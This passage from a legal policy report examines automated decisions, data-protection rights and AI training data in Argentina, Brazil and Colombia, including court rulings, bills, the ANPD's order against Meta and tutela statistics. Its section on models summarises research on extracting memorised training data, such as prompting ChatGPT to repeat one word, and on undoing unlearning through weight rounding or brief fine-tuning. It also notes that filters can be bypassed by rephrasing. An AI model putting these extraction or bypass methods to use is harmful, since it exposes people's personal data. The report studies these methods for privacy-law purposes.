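In the cases against 99, the expert had to determine how the app distributes rides and sets prices, and whether it penalises drivers who decline trips. Judges who allowed such reports let only the expert team see the source code and datasets, and limited the final report to what was relevant to managing the drivers. A borrower could propose the same arrangement in an ordinary lawsuit against a bank. An expert could then check how often loan officers depart from the score, without the bank having to show its model to the borrower or a competitor.

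### Automated refusals by the INSS

Brazil's social security agency, the INSS, uses software to decide many applications for pensions and other benefits. The software compares each application with the CNIS, the national register of people's jobs and contributions, and can refuse it without an official reading the documents. These refusals are very clear examples of solely automated decisions, but claimants can challenge them without relying on article 20.

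In RE 631.240 (2014), Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) ruled that a person must apply to the social security agency (INSS) before suing for a benefit, but doesn't have to appeal within the agency. Someone who receives an automated refusal can therefore go straight to federal court. Smaller claims go to a special federal court, where the first stage is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The judge decides whether the person is entitled to the benefit, without reviewing the software, and can order the INSS to pay it.

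This is much better than a review under the LGPD, in which the agency would reexamine its own decision with no deadline. A claimant who mainly wants someone to read her documents can also ask a federal judge to make the INSS reopen the application, arguing that it gave no proper reasons for the refusal. If the INSS refused her because a job was missing from the CNIS, social security law lets her have the register corrected at any time by providing evidence.

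All of this depends on the person going to court, and someone who receives an instant refusal on a phone may not go because they assume the computer is right. A judge can also only enforce an entitlement that exists. The law defines who qualifies for a pension, but nobody is entitled to a bank loan, so a refused borrower has no equivalent claim.

### Colombia: due process without a statute

Colombian claimants have to build a case from the constitution, which guarantees equality in article 13 and due process in judicial and administrative proceedings in article 29. Article 29 can be powerful against a public body. In ruling C-038 of 2020, on fines from traffic cameras, the Corte Constitucional struck down a rule that made a vehicle's owner jointly liable for the offence. The court allowed the cameras to stay, but a camera identifies a number plate, and the state may not punish an owner without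 establishing that the owner personally broke the law.

The same court dealt directly with AI in T-323 of 2024, summarised in the Corte Constitucional's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez* (2024). The mother of an autistic child had brought a tutela to make his health insurer exempt his therapies from fees and pay for his transport. The appeal judge included in his judgment legal questions he had asked ChatGPT about the child's rights, along with its answers.

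The Corte Constitucional held that due process includes the right to a human judge, and that AI can't replace one however simple the case. It accepted AI for administrative work, for correcting and summarising text under supervision, and for support that doesn't involve creating content, interpreting facts or solving cases. The court let the appeal ruling stand because the judge had given his reasons and reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. He met the duty of privacy by entering no personal data, but didn't fully meet the duties of transparency and responsibility, which require a judge to disclose what the tool did and where its output appears, and to check that output. The court ordered the child's transport and told the health bodies involved to stop charging him.

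The court's attention to the order of events is useful to someone facing an AI-assisted decision. A person who reaches a reasoned view before consulting a system hasn't handed over the decision. The borrower's loan officer saw the score before forming a view. But the order was easy to establish in T-323 because the judge had printed the exchange in his ruling. An official who pastes in an answer without mentioning it leaves no such record, and the court could only instruct judges to disclose their use of AI.

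The ruling binds judges, and the court extended its effects to other judicial proceedings until the judiciary's governing body or Congress issued rules. It doesn't bind a ministry in the same way, because the right to a human judge applies to courts. A welfare applicant could still rely on the court's other arguments, including that decisions need real reasons, that a tool may invent information and that its biases may decide the case. Joint Directive 007 should also help her find out how to object.

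A private lender's decision is much harder to challenge. The Corte Constitucional has long accepted that banks may choose their customers, and it intervenes when a refusal has no objective reason and shuts a person out of the financial system. In SU-157 of 1999, it found that a bank had an objective reason to turn away someone on a United States sanctions list. A bank would argue that a low score is also an objective reason. The borrower would do better to argue that using her postcode violated her right to equality, but few people could prove discrimination without data on other applicants.

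### Proposed new rights

Colombia came closest to changing this in 2025. Members of Congress filed a bill, *Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria número 214 de 2025 Cámara* (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025), that would have given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects. It copied the GDPR's three exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person could have obtained human intervention and an explanation, and contested the result.

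The bill had two important gaps for the people this right is supposed to help. It gave no right to human intervention where a law authorised the automated decision, and a welfare agency would normally rely on such a law. It also exempted data covered by Law 1266 of 2008, the credit data law, from everything except general principles such as explainability, so the refused borrower would probably have had no new right to contest her refusal.

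The House merged this bill with government bill 274. The Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para segundo debate* (2025), the report that sent the merged text to the full House in November, was more specific about the reviewer. The controller would have to provide a person able to assess the context, comment on the system's logic and reverse an unfair decision. These abilities are close to what the research suggests a useful reviewer needs. The right still covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a manager's signature could have put a decision outside its scope.

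The merged bill had gone through public hearings by the end of the year, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC No. 10* (2025), but it lapsed when Congress changed. Ordinary bills that have passed a first debate carry over to the next legislative year, but statutory bills, which Colombia requires for fundamental rights, do not. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC No. 16* (2026), which covers the new Congress's first weeks up to 6 August, doesn't list the merged bill among those that continue. It doesn't list the government's separate AI bill either, though that bill had received a favourable report for its first debate (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate*, 2025).

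A replacement doesn't look imminent. Lawyers interviewed in Semana's *La privacidad entra en la era de la IA* (2026) doubted that the new government would prioritise data protection reform, and one pointed out that President Abelardo De La Espriella's programme contains no specific proposal on it. AI regulation has better prospects, since Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) places it on the government's agenda. Among the bills filed by August, Senate bill 65 lists human supervision as a principle, and *Proyecto de Ley número 102 de 2026 Cámara* (2026) aims for explainability and human supervision when public bodies automate their procedures. Neither comes close to giving people a right they could enforce against a bank.

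In December 2025 the SIC also published recommendations for adapting data protection law to AI, drawn up under the national AI policy. *Personal Data Protection Framework in Relation to AI* (2025), a notice from the law firm OlarteMoure, reports that the SIC named profiling and automated decisions among the risks and proposed steps for the short, medium and long term. Neither the recommendations nor the SIC's 2024 guidelines on AI create rights. Viloria Núñez (2026), in *Fortaleciendo la protección de datos personales*, describes the guidelines as interpretations of existing duties.

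Brazil's proposal goes further. The Senate passed AI bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies worked on it through 2025 without bringing it to a final vote that year. For high-risk systems, the Senate's text gives affected people the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to have a human review it, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. These rights cover a system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions, so they would still apply when a human uses a system's score and signs the final decision. The ANPD opened a consultation on AI and the review of automated decisions in November 2024, and included the subject in its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. It could define "solely" and set a deadline for reviews, but it can't use regulation to restore a duty that the president vetoed.

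In 2023, Argentina's executive sent Congress a bill to replace Law 25.326, based on a draft by the AAIP. It would have extended protection to private companies' decisions, and to harmful decisions based only partly on automated processing. Congress didn't pass it, and bills there lapse after about two years if neither chamber approves them. Article 20 was still unchanged at the end of 2025, so an Argentine turned down by a bank's software has no statutory right to have the decision reconsidered.

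## Can people get their data out of training sets and trained models?

A credit bureau keeps a record under the borrower's name, so she can ask the bureau to correct it. Chatbot developers train their models on web pages and users' posts, and it is much harder to find one person's data in a trained model. Suppose a news site reported that police had arrested her for fraud but never added that a judge cleared her, and a chatbot now tells anyone who asks that she is a fraudster.

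### From a web page to an answer

A program called a crawler copies the page containing the news story, although a social media company can skip this step because it already holds its users' posts. The developer then cleans the text, removes duplicates and stores the rest as a training set.

During training, the model processes this text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next one. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Each page slightly changes a great many weights, which a great many other pages also change, so no particular group of weights corresponds to the borrower's record. At the last stage, someone types a question and the model writes an answer token by token. The chatbot may search the web first, and a filter may check the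 answer before the user sees it.

| Stage | Access | Correction | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page or post | She asks the site what it holds | The site updates the story | The site removes it or tells crawlers to stay away |
| Training set | The developer searches for her and sends the passages | The developer replaces the old text | The developer deletes it before the next training run |
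| Weights | She can only test the model with questions | Further training on the right facts, with uncertain results | Retraining or machine unlearning |
| Output | The company sends any stored answers about her | The company supplies the missing fact | A filter blocks the statement |

A correction at one stage doesn't automatically reach the next. If the site corrects its story, the developer still has the old copy, and the model's weights stay the same. But a chatbot that searches the web might find the correction and give the right answer the same day.

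Chatbots sometimes invent false claims about people, which leaves no source page to correct or delete. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot had stopped repeating the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

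### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, people can exercise their rights over the model itself, and a company that uses someone else's model may have to ask how the developer trained it. If the model contains no personal data, those rights cover only the training set, the questions people type and the answers they get.

Models can memorise text from their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorised against its training data. They found 604 that were, including 16 with private individuals' contact details. Some memorised passages came from a single document, though possibly repeated several times within it. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually began producing other text,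 and for about $200 the team extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. Developers have since added safeguards, so these figures don't measure today's models.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) knew of such attacks when it argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. It gives the example of an invented person, Mia Müller. A model handles her name as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The authority contrasts these fragments with vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which the CJEU has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or thing.

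The HmbBfDI also argues that extraction attacks don't change the legal position. European law considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Attacks take expertise and may be illegal in Germany, and proving that the model didn't produce a match by chance requires the original training set. The authority concludes that people can assert their rights over training, inputs and outputs but not over the model, and that unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

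The argument that a model stores only fragments of a name is not very convincing, since any computer file stores a name as smaller pieces. A better test is whether someone can get the name and the facts attached to it back out. The authority replies that a key can restore the whole of an encrypted text, while nothing can restore a whole training set. That is true, but Mia Müller doesn't need the whole training set. If the model gives out her unlisted phone number, she can recognise it without seeing the training data, and the model could not plausibly have produced it by chance.

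The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position in the same month as Hamburg. It thinks a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they appeared often in training. These are pseudonymised, meaning that only someone with a key, in this case the prompt, can link them to a person. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt depends on the application.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, also rejected a single answer for all models. Ireland's authority had asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

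- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set;
- someone obtains such data by asking questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

When authorities assess whether a model is anonymous, they must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data from it. They must decide case by case on the developer's evidence. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

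The EDPB and Hamburg also disagree about the consequences of unlawful training. If personal data remain in the model, the EDPB expects a company that adopts it to have appropriately checked how the developer trained it. An authority can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. A developer that trained a model unlawfully could therefore still have a lawful product, although it might be fined.

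Others have since moved away from Hamburg's view. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can themselves be personal data and that people's rights extend to the information embedded in them. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models based on the premise that they can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. In September 2025 the CJEU held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who can identify the person. This ruling fits VISCHER's position better than Hamburg's.

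In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions in copyright cases about whether trained models store their training data. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because they did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because simple prompts produced them almost word for word. The cases involved different models and different evidence. The Munich judges could see the lyrics in the models' output, which suggests that a claimant who can get a model to reproduce the data is in a much better position than one who argues from how models work in general.

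No high court in Argentina, Brazil or Colombia seems to have ruled on this question. Brazil's LGPD is the easiest of the three countries' laws to apply, because article 12 treats anonymised data as personal if someone can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable efforts, which is close to the EDPB's test. Argentina's and Colombia's statutes define a database as an organised set of personal data. A developer would argue that a model's weights are not a set of anyone's data, let alone an organised one. A claimant would have to argue that the system is organised enough because it returns facts about her when someone types her name.

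### Removing data from a model

**Full retraining** is the cleanest method. The developer deletes the person's data and trains a new model on the rest. A bank's scoring model may take only minutes to retrain, but removing one borrower from 100,000 would hardly change anyone's score, including hers. Training a large language model can cost many millions of dollars, so no developer will repeat it for one request.

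**Sharded retraining** removes someone's data with less computation than retraining the whole model. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the method, known as SISA, in a paper first posted in 2019. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. To delete someone's data, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained it.

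Suppose training on all the data costs $100,000, and the developer splits the data into 20 shards that cost $5,000 each to train on. If every request concerns one record in a random shard, a batch of n requests affects 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) shards on average.

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 8.0 | about $40,000 |
| 100 | 19.9 | about $99,000 |

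Retraining only the shards that held the deleted data saves almost nothing at 100 deletion requests, and a social network with millions of users could easily get more than that. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. The loss is severe for language models, which need enormous amounts of text. A news story that many sites copied may also be in every shard, so removing it could mean retraining every model.

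**Approximate unlearning** changes the existing model instead of replacing it. The developer collects the text to forget and a sample of text whose effects the model should keep. Further training then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the text to keep − λ × error on the text to forget

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted text wrong, and λ sets how much that counts. If λ is too low, the model retains the facts, and if it's too high, the model gets worse at everything else. Other versions train the model to say it doesn't know, or disrupt how it processes a subject internally. The developer stops when the model fails questions about the unwanted material but still does well on the rest.

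A model can fail those questions and still contain the information. In a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rounding a model's weights to four bits, a routine way to run it on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. These methods had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original model's.

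Other teams recovered information with a little extra training. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then tested them on others. This restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Zora Che and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

Most of these tests used subjects such as hazardous biology or sets of general facts, and removing one person could be easier or harder. An attacker who wants the borrower's phone number may know no other facts about her to train on, but rounding the weights requires no knowledge of her. Both methods need access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model further, so unlearning protects people better when a company runs the model on its own servers than when anyone can download it.

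**Output filters** block certain answers without changing the model. They are quick and cheap to add, but they can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also refused to write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Blocking a name stops true statements as well as false ones, and it affects everyone else with that name. A filter for a particular claim would be fairer but easier to get around by rephrasing the question. Someone who downloads a model can also run it without the company's filter.

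Leaving data out before training seems much more robust than removing it afterward. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of a training set before building models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than the 16 steps in Che's tests. However, they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

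### The ANPD's order against Meta

Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, did intervene early. Meta announced that from 26 June 2024 it could use public posts from Facebook and Instagram to train its generative AI. In a complaint to the ANPD, the consumer group Idec (2024) pointed out that Meta had notified European users by email and app message. Brazilians could find out only by reading the company's privacy pages.

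On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The LGPD doesn't allow this for sensitive data, and posts and photos can reveal religion, politics or sexuality. People who had shared things with friends and family years earlier could not have expected this use. Meta hadn't shown how training on children's posts served their best interests. Users also had to go through eight steps to reach the objection form, while the legal news site Migalhas counted three clicks in the EU.

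Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but on 10 July the ANPD kept the order in force because Meta had promised safeguards without giving a date. It did allow the company five more working days to certify that it had stopped. Meta also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that month.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, except for the data of people under 18. In return, Meta agreed to:

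- notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began;
- give users and non-users a link to a simpler objection form;
- pseudonymise data before training, and protect them against attempts to re-identify people.

Meta would start notifying Brazilians on 10 September that they could refuse to have their data used to train its AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives a narrower right. Under article 18 §2, people can object to processing done without their consent only if the controller is breaking the law. Meta's form didn't require users to prove a violation, so the regulator obtained more for them than most could have won individually.

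Neither Meta nor the ANPD seems to have published how many people objected or how many objections Meta accepted. The form also had limits. Meta's notices to Europeans in 2024 warned that it might still process information about someone who objected, for instance if they appeared in a photo another user had shared. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it's unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before the suspension and, if so, what would happen to those data. An objection would not affect a model Meta had already trained.

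The ANPD left open whether legitimate interest can justify AI training, and continued its inspection. In 2025 it was still deciding how Idec and the children's rights group Instituto Alana could take part. Under rules the ANPD (2025) proposed, such groups could normally make one submission and see only the public documents. They would not be parties, even if their complaint led to the case. Idec could therefore argue that Meta's safeguards were inadequate, but might not be allowed to read the evidence about them.

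A Cologne court faced much the same question in May 2025 and refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult European users. It provisionally accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, partly because Meta had notified users and given them a way to object. The two outcomes are similar, but Brazilians were notified only after a regulator had stopped the processing.

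Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that the order would very likely encourage other companies to be less open about their use of data. He has a point, because Meta drew attention by changing a public policy, and a company that quietly scrapes the web gives people no such prompt to complain. Regulators can address this by inspecting companies that make no announcement. The ANPD carried out four inspections on scraping and data aggregators under its 2024–2025 plan, but it postponed its overdue guidance on scraping to the first half of 2026, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026).

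The regulator has since paid more attention to AI outputs. In January 2026 the ANPD (2026) began to examine possible LGPD breaches involving Grok, the AI system on the social network X. After two decrees in May gave it new powers, the ANPD (2026) also planned to monitor AI apps and app stores over intimate images made with AI.

### Colombia's circular and the absence of lawsuits

Colombia's SIC has dealt with training through general instructions in its AI guidelines, External Circular 002 of 21 August 2024. The circular requires developers to show that using personal data is suitable, necessary and proportionate, to assess the effects on privacy before building a high-risk system, and to hold back or take precautions if they can't tell how much harm the system might do.

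The most important instruction for chatbots is that information isn't legally public just because anyone can reach it online. A developer that scrapes Colombians' private data needs their consent under Law 1581. Hardly any developer could get consent from everyone whose name is on the web, so a strict reading would make much ordinary web scraping unlawful.

Article 5 of Argentina's Law 25.326 does not require consent to use data from public sources with unrestricted access. Brazil's LGPD does not require consent to use data that people have clearly made public themselves. Those people keep their other rights, though, and any use must respect the purpose for which the data became available.

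The SIC doesn't seem to have published any order requiring a developer to delete data from a training set or a model, and the circular sets out no procedure for requesting deletion. Baker McKenzie expected the SIC to continue its dawn raids and information requests in 2025, with a particular focus on AI. Argentina's AAIP doesn't seem to have issued a deletion order either, although two lawyers asked it in 2024 to act against Meta's training policy.

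No court in Argentina, Brazil or Colombia seems to have published a judgment on a habeas data claim, or any other personal data claim, against an AI company over training data or a chatbot's false statements. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the use of its journalism, but it relied on copyright and unfair competition. In Argentina, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then vice-president, went to court in 2020 after Google's information panel described her as "thief of the Argentine nation". That case did not involve a chatbot, and she asked for an expert examination of Google's records.

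Part of the reason for the lack of cases is that foreign companies are hard to sue and claimants usually can't show that their data were in the training set. The developer can also respond to a complaint about false output by adding a filter, and a judge may then treat the case as moot, as happened with the phone company WOM.

Colombia has a useful precedent about web pages, T-277 of 2015. A woman complained that a search for her name led to an old article in the newspaper El Tiempo about a criminal case that had ended without a conviction. The Corte Constitucional ordered the newspaper to update the article and to keep it out of searches for her name with tools such as robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. It gave no order against Google, because Google had not written the article.

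A chatbot company would find that last point harder to use. A search engine points to a page that someone else wrote, but a chatbot composes its own sentences. If it writes that the borrower committed fraud when the newspaper reported only her arrest, the company can't blame the newspaper.

### When is the best time to object?

An objection works best before training, when the developer has nothing to undo. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, offering an unconditional opt-out, and keeping a list of people who don't want their data collected from particular sites. These measures all depend on people knowing about the collection. Meta could email its users because it had their addresses. A company that scrapes a news site has no such contact with the people in the stories, so a rule on what developers may collect protects them better than a right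 to object.

For someone who is already being harmed, it is better to seek correction of the chatbot's output. The borrower can prove what the chatbot says with a few dated screenshots, and she doesn't have to settle whether weights are personal data, since even Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that people can demand correction of outputs. She should also ask the developer to remove the old story from its training set. That won't change the current model, but developers replace their models often, and the next one can be trained without the story.

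Asking a developer to remove personal data from an already trained model is the least promising option for an individual. Retraining the model would be disproportionate for one request, and the person couldn't check whether unlearning, which tries to remove the data's influence without full retraining, had worked. Regulators are better placed to threaten a developer with deletion of its model, because they can act for everyone in the dataset and demand the developer's test results.

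If a news site reported a woman's arrest and a judge later cleared her, she should be careful about using robots.txt the way the Colombian court did. If the site updates its story but also blocks crawlers, a chatbot that searches the web can't read that the judge cleared her, while the chatbot's developer still has its old copy about the arrest. She would do better to get the story corrected and leave it open to crawlers, at least until the chatbot's answer changes.

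## How often are these rights used, and who wins?

Colombians invoke habeas data in thousands of tutelas a year, and Brazilian courts now produce more than 20,000 documents a year that mention the LGPD. Neither count was designed to single out cases about decisions made with software. Colombia's best count is one row in a study of health and social security claims, and the Brazilian count includes rulings that mention the LGPD regardless of who sued or why.

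### Counting tutelas in Colombia

Colombian judges must send every tutela to the Corte Constitucional, which chooses a few to review. The Defensoría del Pueblo, the national ombudsman, uses the Court's database to count the cases and the rights that claimants invoke.

| Year | All tutelas | Tutelas invoking habeas data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 607,499 | 3,134 | 0.52% |
| 2018 | 607,308 | 4,709 | 0.78% |
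| 2022 | 619,336 | At least 6,400 | At least 1% |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from the ombudsman's *Situación de derechos humanos y derecho internacional humanitario en Colombia 2018*, and those for 2022 from the Defensoría del Pueblo's *La tutela y los derechos a la salud y a la seguridad* (2023).

In 2022, 294,652 tutelas invoked the right of petition, the constitutional right to a prompt and clear answer to a request. Of these, 2.18%, or about 6,400, also invoked habeas data. This is a minimum for habeas data tutelas that year, because it excludes those that did not invoke the right of petition.

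The other rights in the report give a rough idea of how many people that could be. About 23% of tutelas over due process also invoked petition, as did about 23% of those over social security. If habeas data followed the same pattern, the total for 2022 would be close to 28,000. That is probably too high, because habeas data claimants normally have to write to the data holder first, so more of them will have an unanswered letter to complain about. The true number is likely to be somewhere in the wide range between the two.

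The growth is also hard to interpret. Habeas data tutelas rose by 50% between 2017 and 2018, while the total number of tutelas stayed flat. Only claims over a person's good name and over reparation for displaced people grew faster. But claims over most of the less common rights also rose that year, possibly because whoever entered the cases had started recording more of the rights in each claim. The number of rights recorded per claim may have risen again later. In 2018 the rights in the ombudsman's table add up to about 677,000, or 1.1 for each tutela. By 2022 the counts for the six most common rights alone added up to 8% more than the number of tutelas.

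An average of 1.1 rights per case is low, because claimants tend to list several. Luis Eduardo Vargas Tapias sued a debt collector acting for the phone company Movistar, and the court joined both credit bureaus to the case. According to the Rama Judicial's *Sentencia No. 00028-2024* (2024), he invoked his rights to a good name, due process, petition and habeas data, in that order. If the database recorded only the first one or two rights, his case would not count as habeas data. Other claimants make what is in substance a habeas data claim without using the term. In a ruling published by the Rama Judicial (2024), a woman asked for the deletion of a bad credit entry that Claro had reported, and argued that the company had violated her right to due process.

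The table also groups tutelas by the year they reached the Court's register, which can be later than the year people filed them. In 2018 a tutela took an average of 142 days to get from the judge who received it to the register, so one filed after mid-August would typically appear in the next year's total.

The 2022 figures are getting old. *Use of Tutela to Access Health Increases in Colombia* (Thompson, 2026) reports the ombudsman's finding that health tutelas rose from about 265,000 in 2024 to about 312,500 in 2025, when they made up 34% of all tutelas. This implies around 920,000 tutelas in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2022. The health figures don't show how much of that increase involves personal data.

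The tutela figures do not include complaints to the SIC. Adding the two together would double-count people who used both, such as Flor Mireya Beltrán Marroquín in Ibagué. The total number of complaints also would not show how often the SIC helps people, since officials close some complaints because the person never wrote to the data holder, while others end in an order to delete an entry.

### What counts as winning a tutela?

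The ombudsman's 2018 report analyses a right separately only if people invoked it in more than 25,000 tutelas, and they invoked habeas data in 4,709. The 2022 results for petition and due process are the closest guide to how habeas data claims fare, because people with claims over credit records often invoke one or both of those rights.

| Result at first instance, 2022 | Petition | Due process |
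|---|---|---|
| Judge granted all or part of the claim | 34.6% | 21.8% |
| Defendant put things right while the case was running | 38.9% | 14.2% |
| Judge denied the claim or declared it inadmissible | 26.2% | 63.4% |

Petition claimants won 35% of the time if only favourable rulings count as wins, 57% if cases the defendant resolved (the middle row) are left out, and 73% if those cases count as wins. The same calculations for due process give 22%, 26% and 36%.

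The highest figure seems the fairest for petition cases, because the claimant wanted an answer and got one. The Defensoría del Pueblo points out that these cases did not need to reach a judge. In about 114,500 tutelas, the defendant was able to answer within days of being sued but had not done so before. WOM's quick correction of a disputed debt in Ibagué was of this kind.

But winning a petition claim can achieve very little. The Corte Constitucional has repeatedly held that an answer can satisfy the right of petition even if it refuses the request. If a bureau ignores a request to delete an entry, then writes during the lawsuit to say the entry is correct, that reply may fully resolve the petition claim. The case would be recorded as a success even though the entry had not been deleted.

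Due process claims are not a good stand-in either. A third of them were against courts and other judicial offices, and another 15% were against traffic authorities, often over fines. Judges are reluctant to reopen other judges' decisions, which must explain some of the 63% of claims that failed. Someone challenging a credit entry because the lender never sent the required warning faces different obstacles, such as proving that they made the prior request.

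These are also first-instance results. In 2018 the losing side appealed in 26% of all tutelas, and the ombudsman's breakdown does not include final outcomes.

The reports give more detail about who is sued and where. The five most frequent defendants in petition cases in 2022 were all public: the agency that compensates victims of the armed conflict, traffic offices, town halls, the courts and the state pension fund. Together they accounted for about 42% of the claims. Banks and credit bureaus are not on that list, although they are the usual defendants in disputes over credit records. Bogotá and the department of Antioquia produced 41% of petition tutelas, with a little over a quarter of the country's population. People there may be more willing to sue, or may live closer to the offices that don't answer their petitions. Still, people filed petition tutelas in 1,050 municipalities, so the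 remedy is also used far from the big cities.

### Brazil's count of data protection rulings

The best figures for Brazil concern the LGPD. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (da Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual project by CEDIS-IDP, a research centre at a Brazilian law school, and Jusbrasil, a legal search company. The researchers searched official gazettes and court websites for documents published between 2 October 2024 and 1 October 2025 that contained "LGPD" or one of three similar terms, then narrowed the results in stages.

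| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| Contain one of the search terms | 24,634 |
| Also discuss data protection in some depth | 8,709 |
| Are also judgments that cite a specific provision of the LGPD | 5,555 |

The second stage removed almost two-thirds of the documents because the judge mentioned the statute only in passing. The LGPD was the central issue in 43% of the remaining 5,555 judgments, or about 2,400. In the rest, it was a side issue, but the judge gave it substantive reasoning. About 70% of the 5,555 were first-instance judgments.

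Jusbrasil's AI tools did most of the sorting. Volunteers checked a random sample of 300 documents and found the tools right about 94% of the time on relevance and on which articles a judge had cited. That is accurate enough for broad patterns but less reassuring for rare categories. Suppose 2% of the judgments (111) cite some article, and the software wrongly adds 1% of the others. The count would rise by 54, and a third of the total would be wrong. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that undetected errors may remain.

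Comparing this edition with earlier ones is risky because the methods have changed. In the first year, about 50 researchers read 274 decisions, while in the latest, 18 volunteers checked the output of software. The scale for relevance has also changed several times. The edition covering October 2022 to October 2023 included 400% more decisions than the one before it, but many of them only named the statute. From the next edition onwards, the team required a citation of a specific provision, so the 2023 total and the 5,555 decisions in this edition don't measure the same thing.

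The raw number of documents, a better basis for comparison, rose 55% in a year, from 15,921 to 24,634. São Paulo's state court produced 29% of the latest documents, down from more than 40% in each of the two previous editions, so litigation over the LGPD is spreading, or at least other courts are putting more of their rulings online.

Individuals bring most of the cases. Banks and other lenders are the most frequent defendants, followed by credit bureaus and debt collectors, then internet platforms. Consumer law is relevant in 68% of the judgments. Typical disputes involve an entry in a credit register, a hijacked social media account, or a data leak that let a fraudster deceive a bank customer.

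The count includes many cases in which nobody is trying to control their own data. Labour law is relevant in about 15% of the judgments. Often a union wants an employer to hand over a list of staff to check compliance with a collective agreement, or an employer wants to use location records to prove when someone was working, and the other side invokes the LGPD to object. These disputes are evidence that judges take the statute seriously, but not that people use it to challenge a record or a decision.

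The articles that judges cite suggest that Brazilians go to court mainly for compensation. Article 42, on liability for damage, and article 44, on unlawful processing, each appear in about 14% of the judgments. The clauses of article 18 on access, correction, and blocking or deleting excessive or unlawfully processed data each appear much less often. Those clauses are the part of the LGPD closest to habeas data. Companies may usually comply with such requests, so few people need to sue. It is equally possible that people don't make the requests, or that lawyers see little point in a lawsuit that yields only a copy of the data.

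### Proving harm in Brazil

Whether claimants win in Brazil often depends on whether they must prove that a company's misuse of their data hurt them, and the STJ has not ruled consistently on this. In 2023 one of its panels held that a leak of ordinary, non-sensitive data does not entitle people to damages unless they show a concrete loss. Many judges now cite that ruling to reject claims, sometimes as an extra reason after finding no link between the company and the leak.

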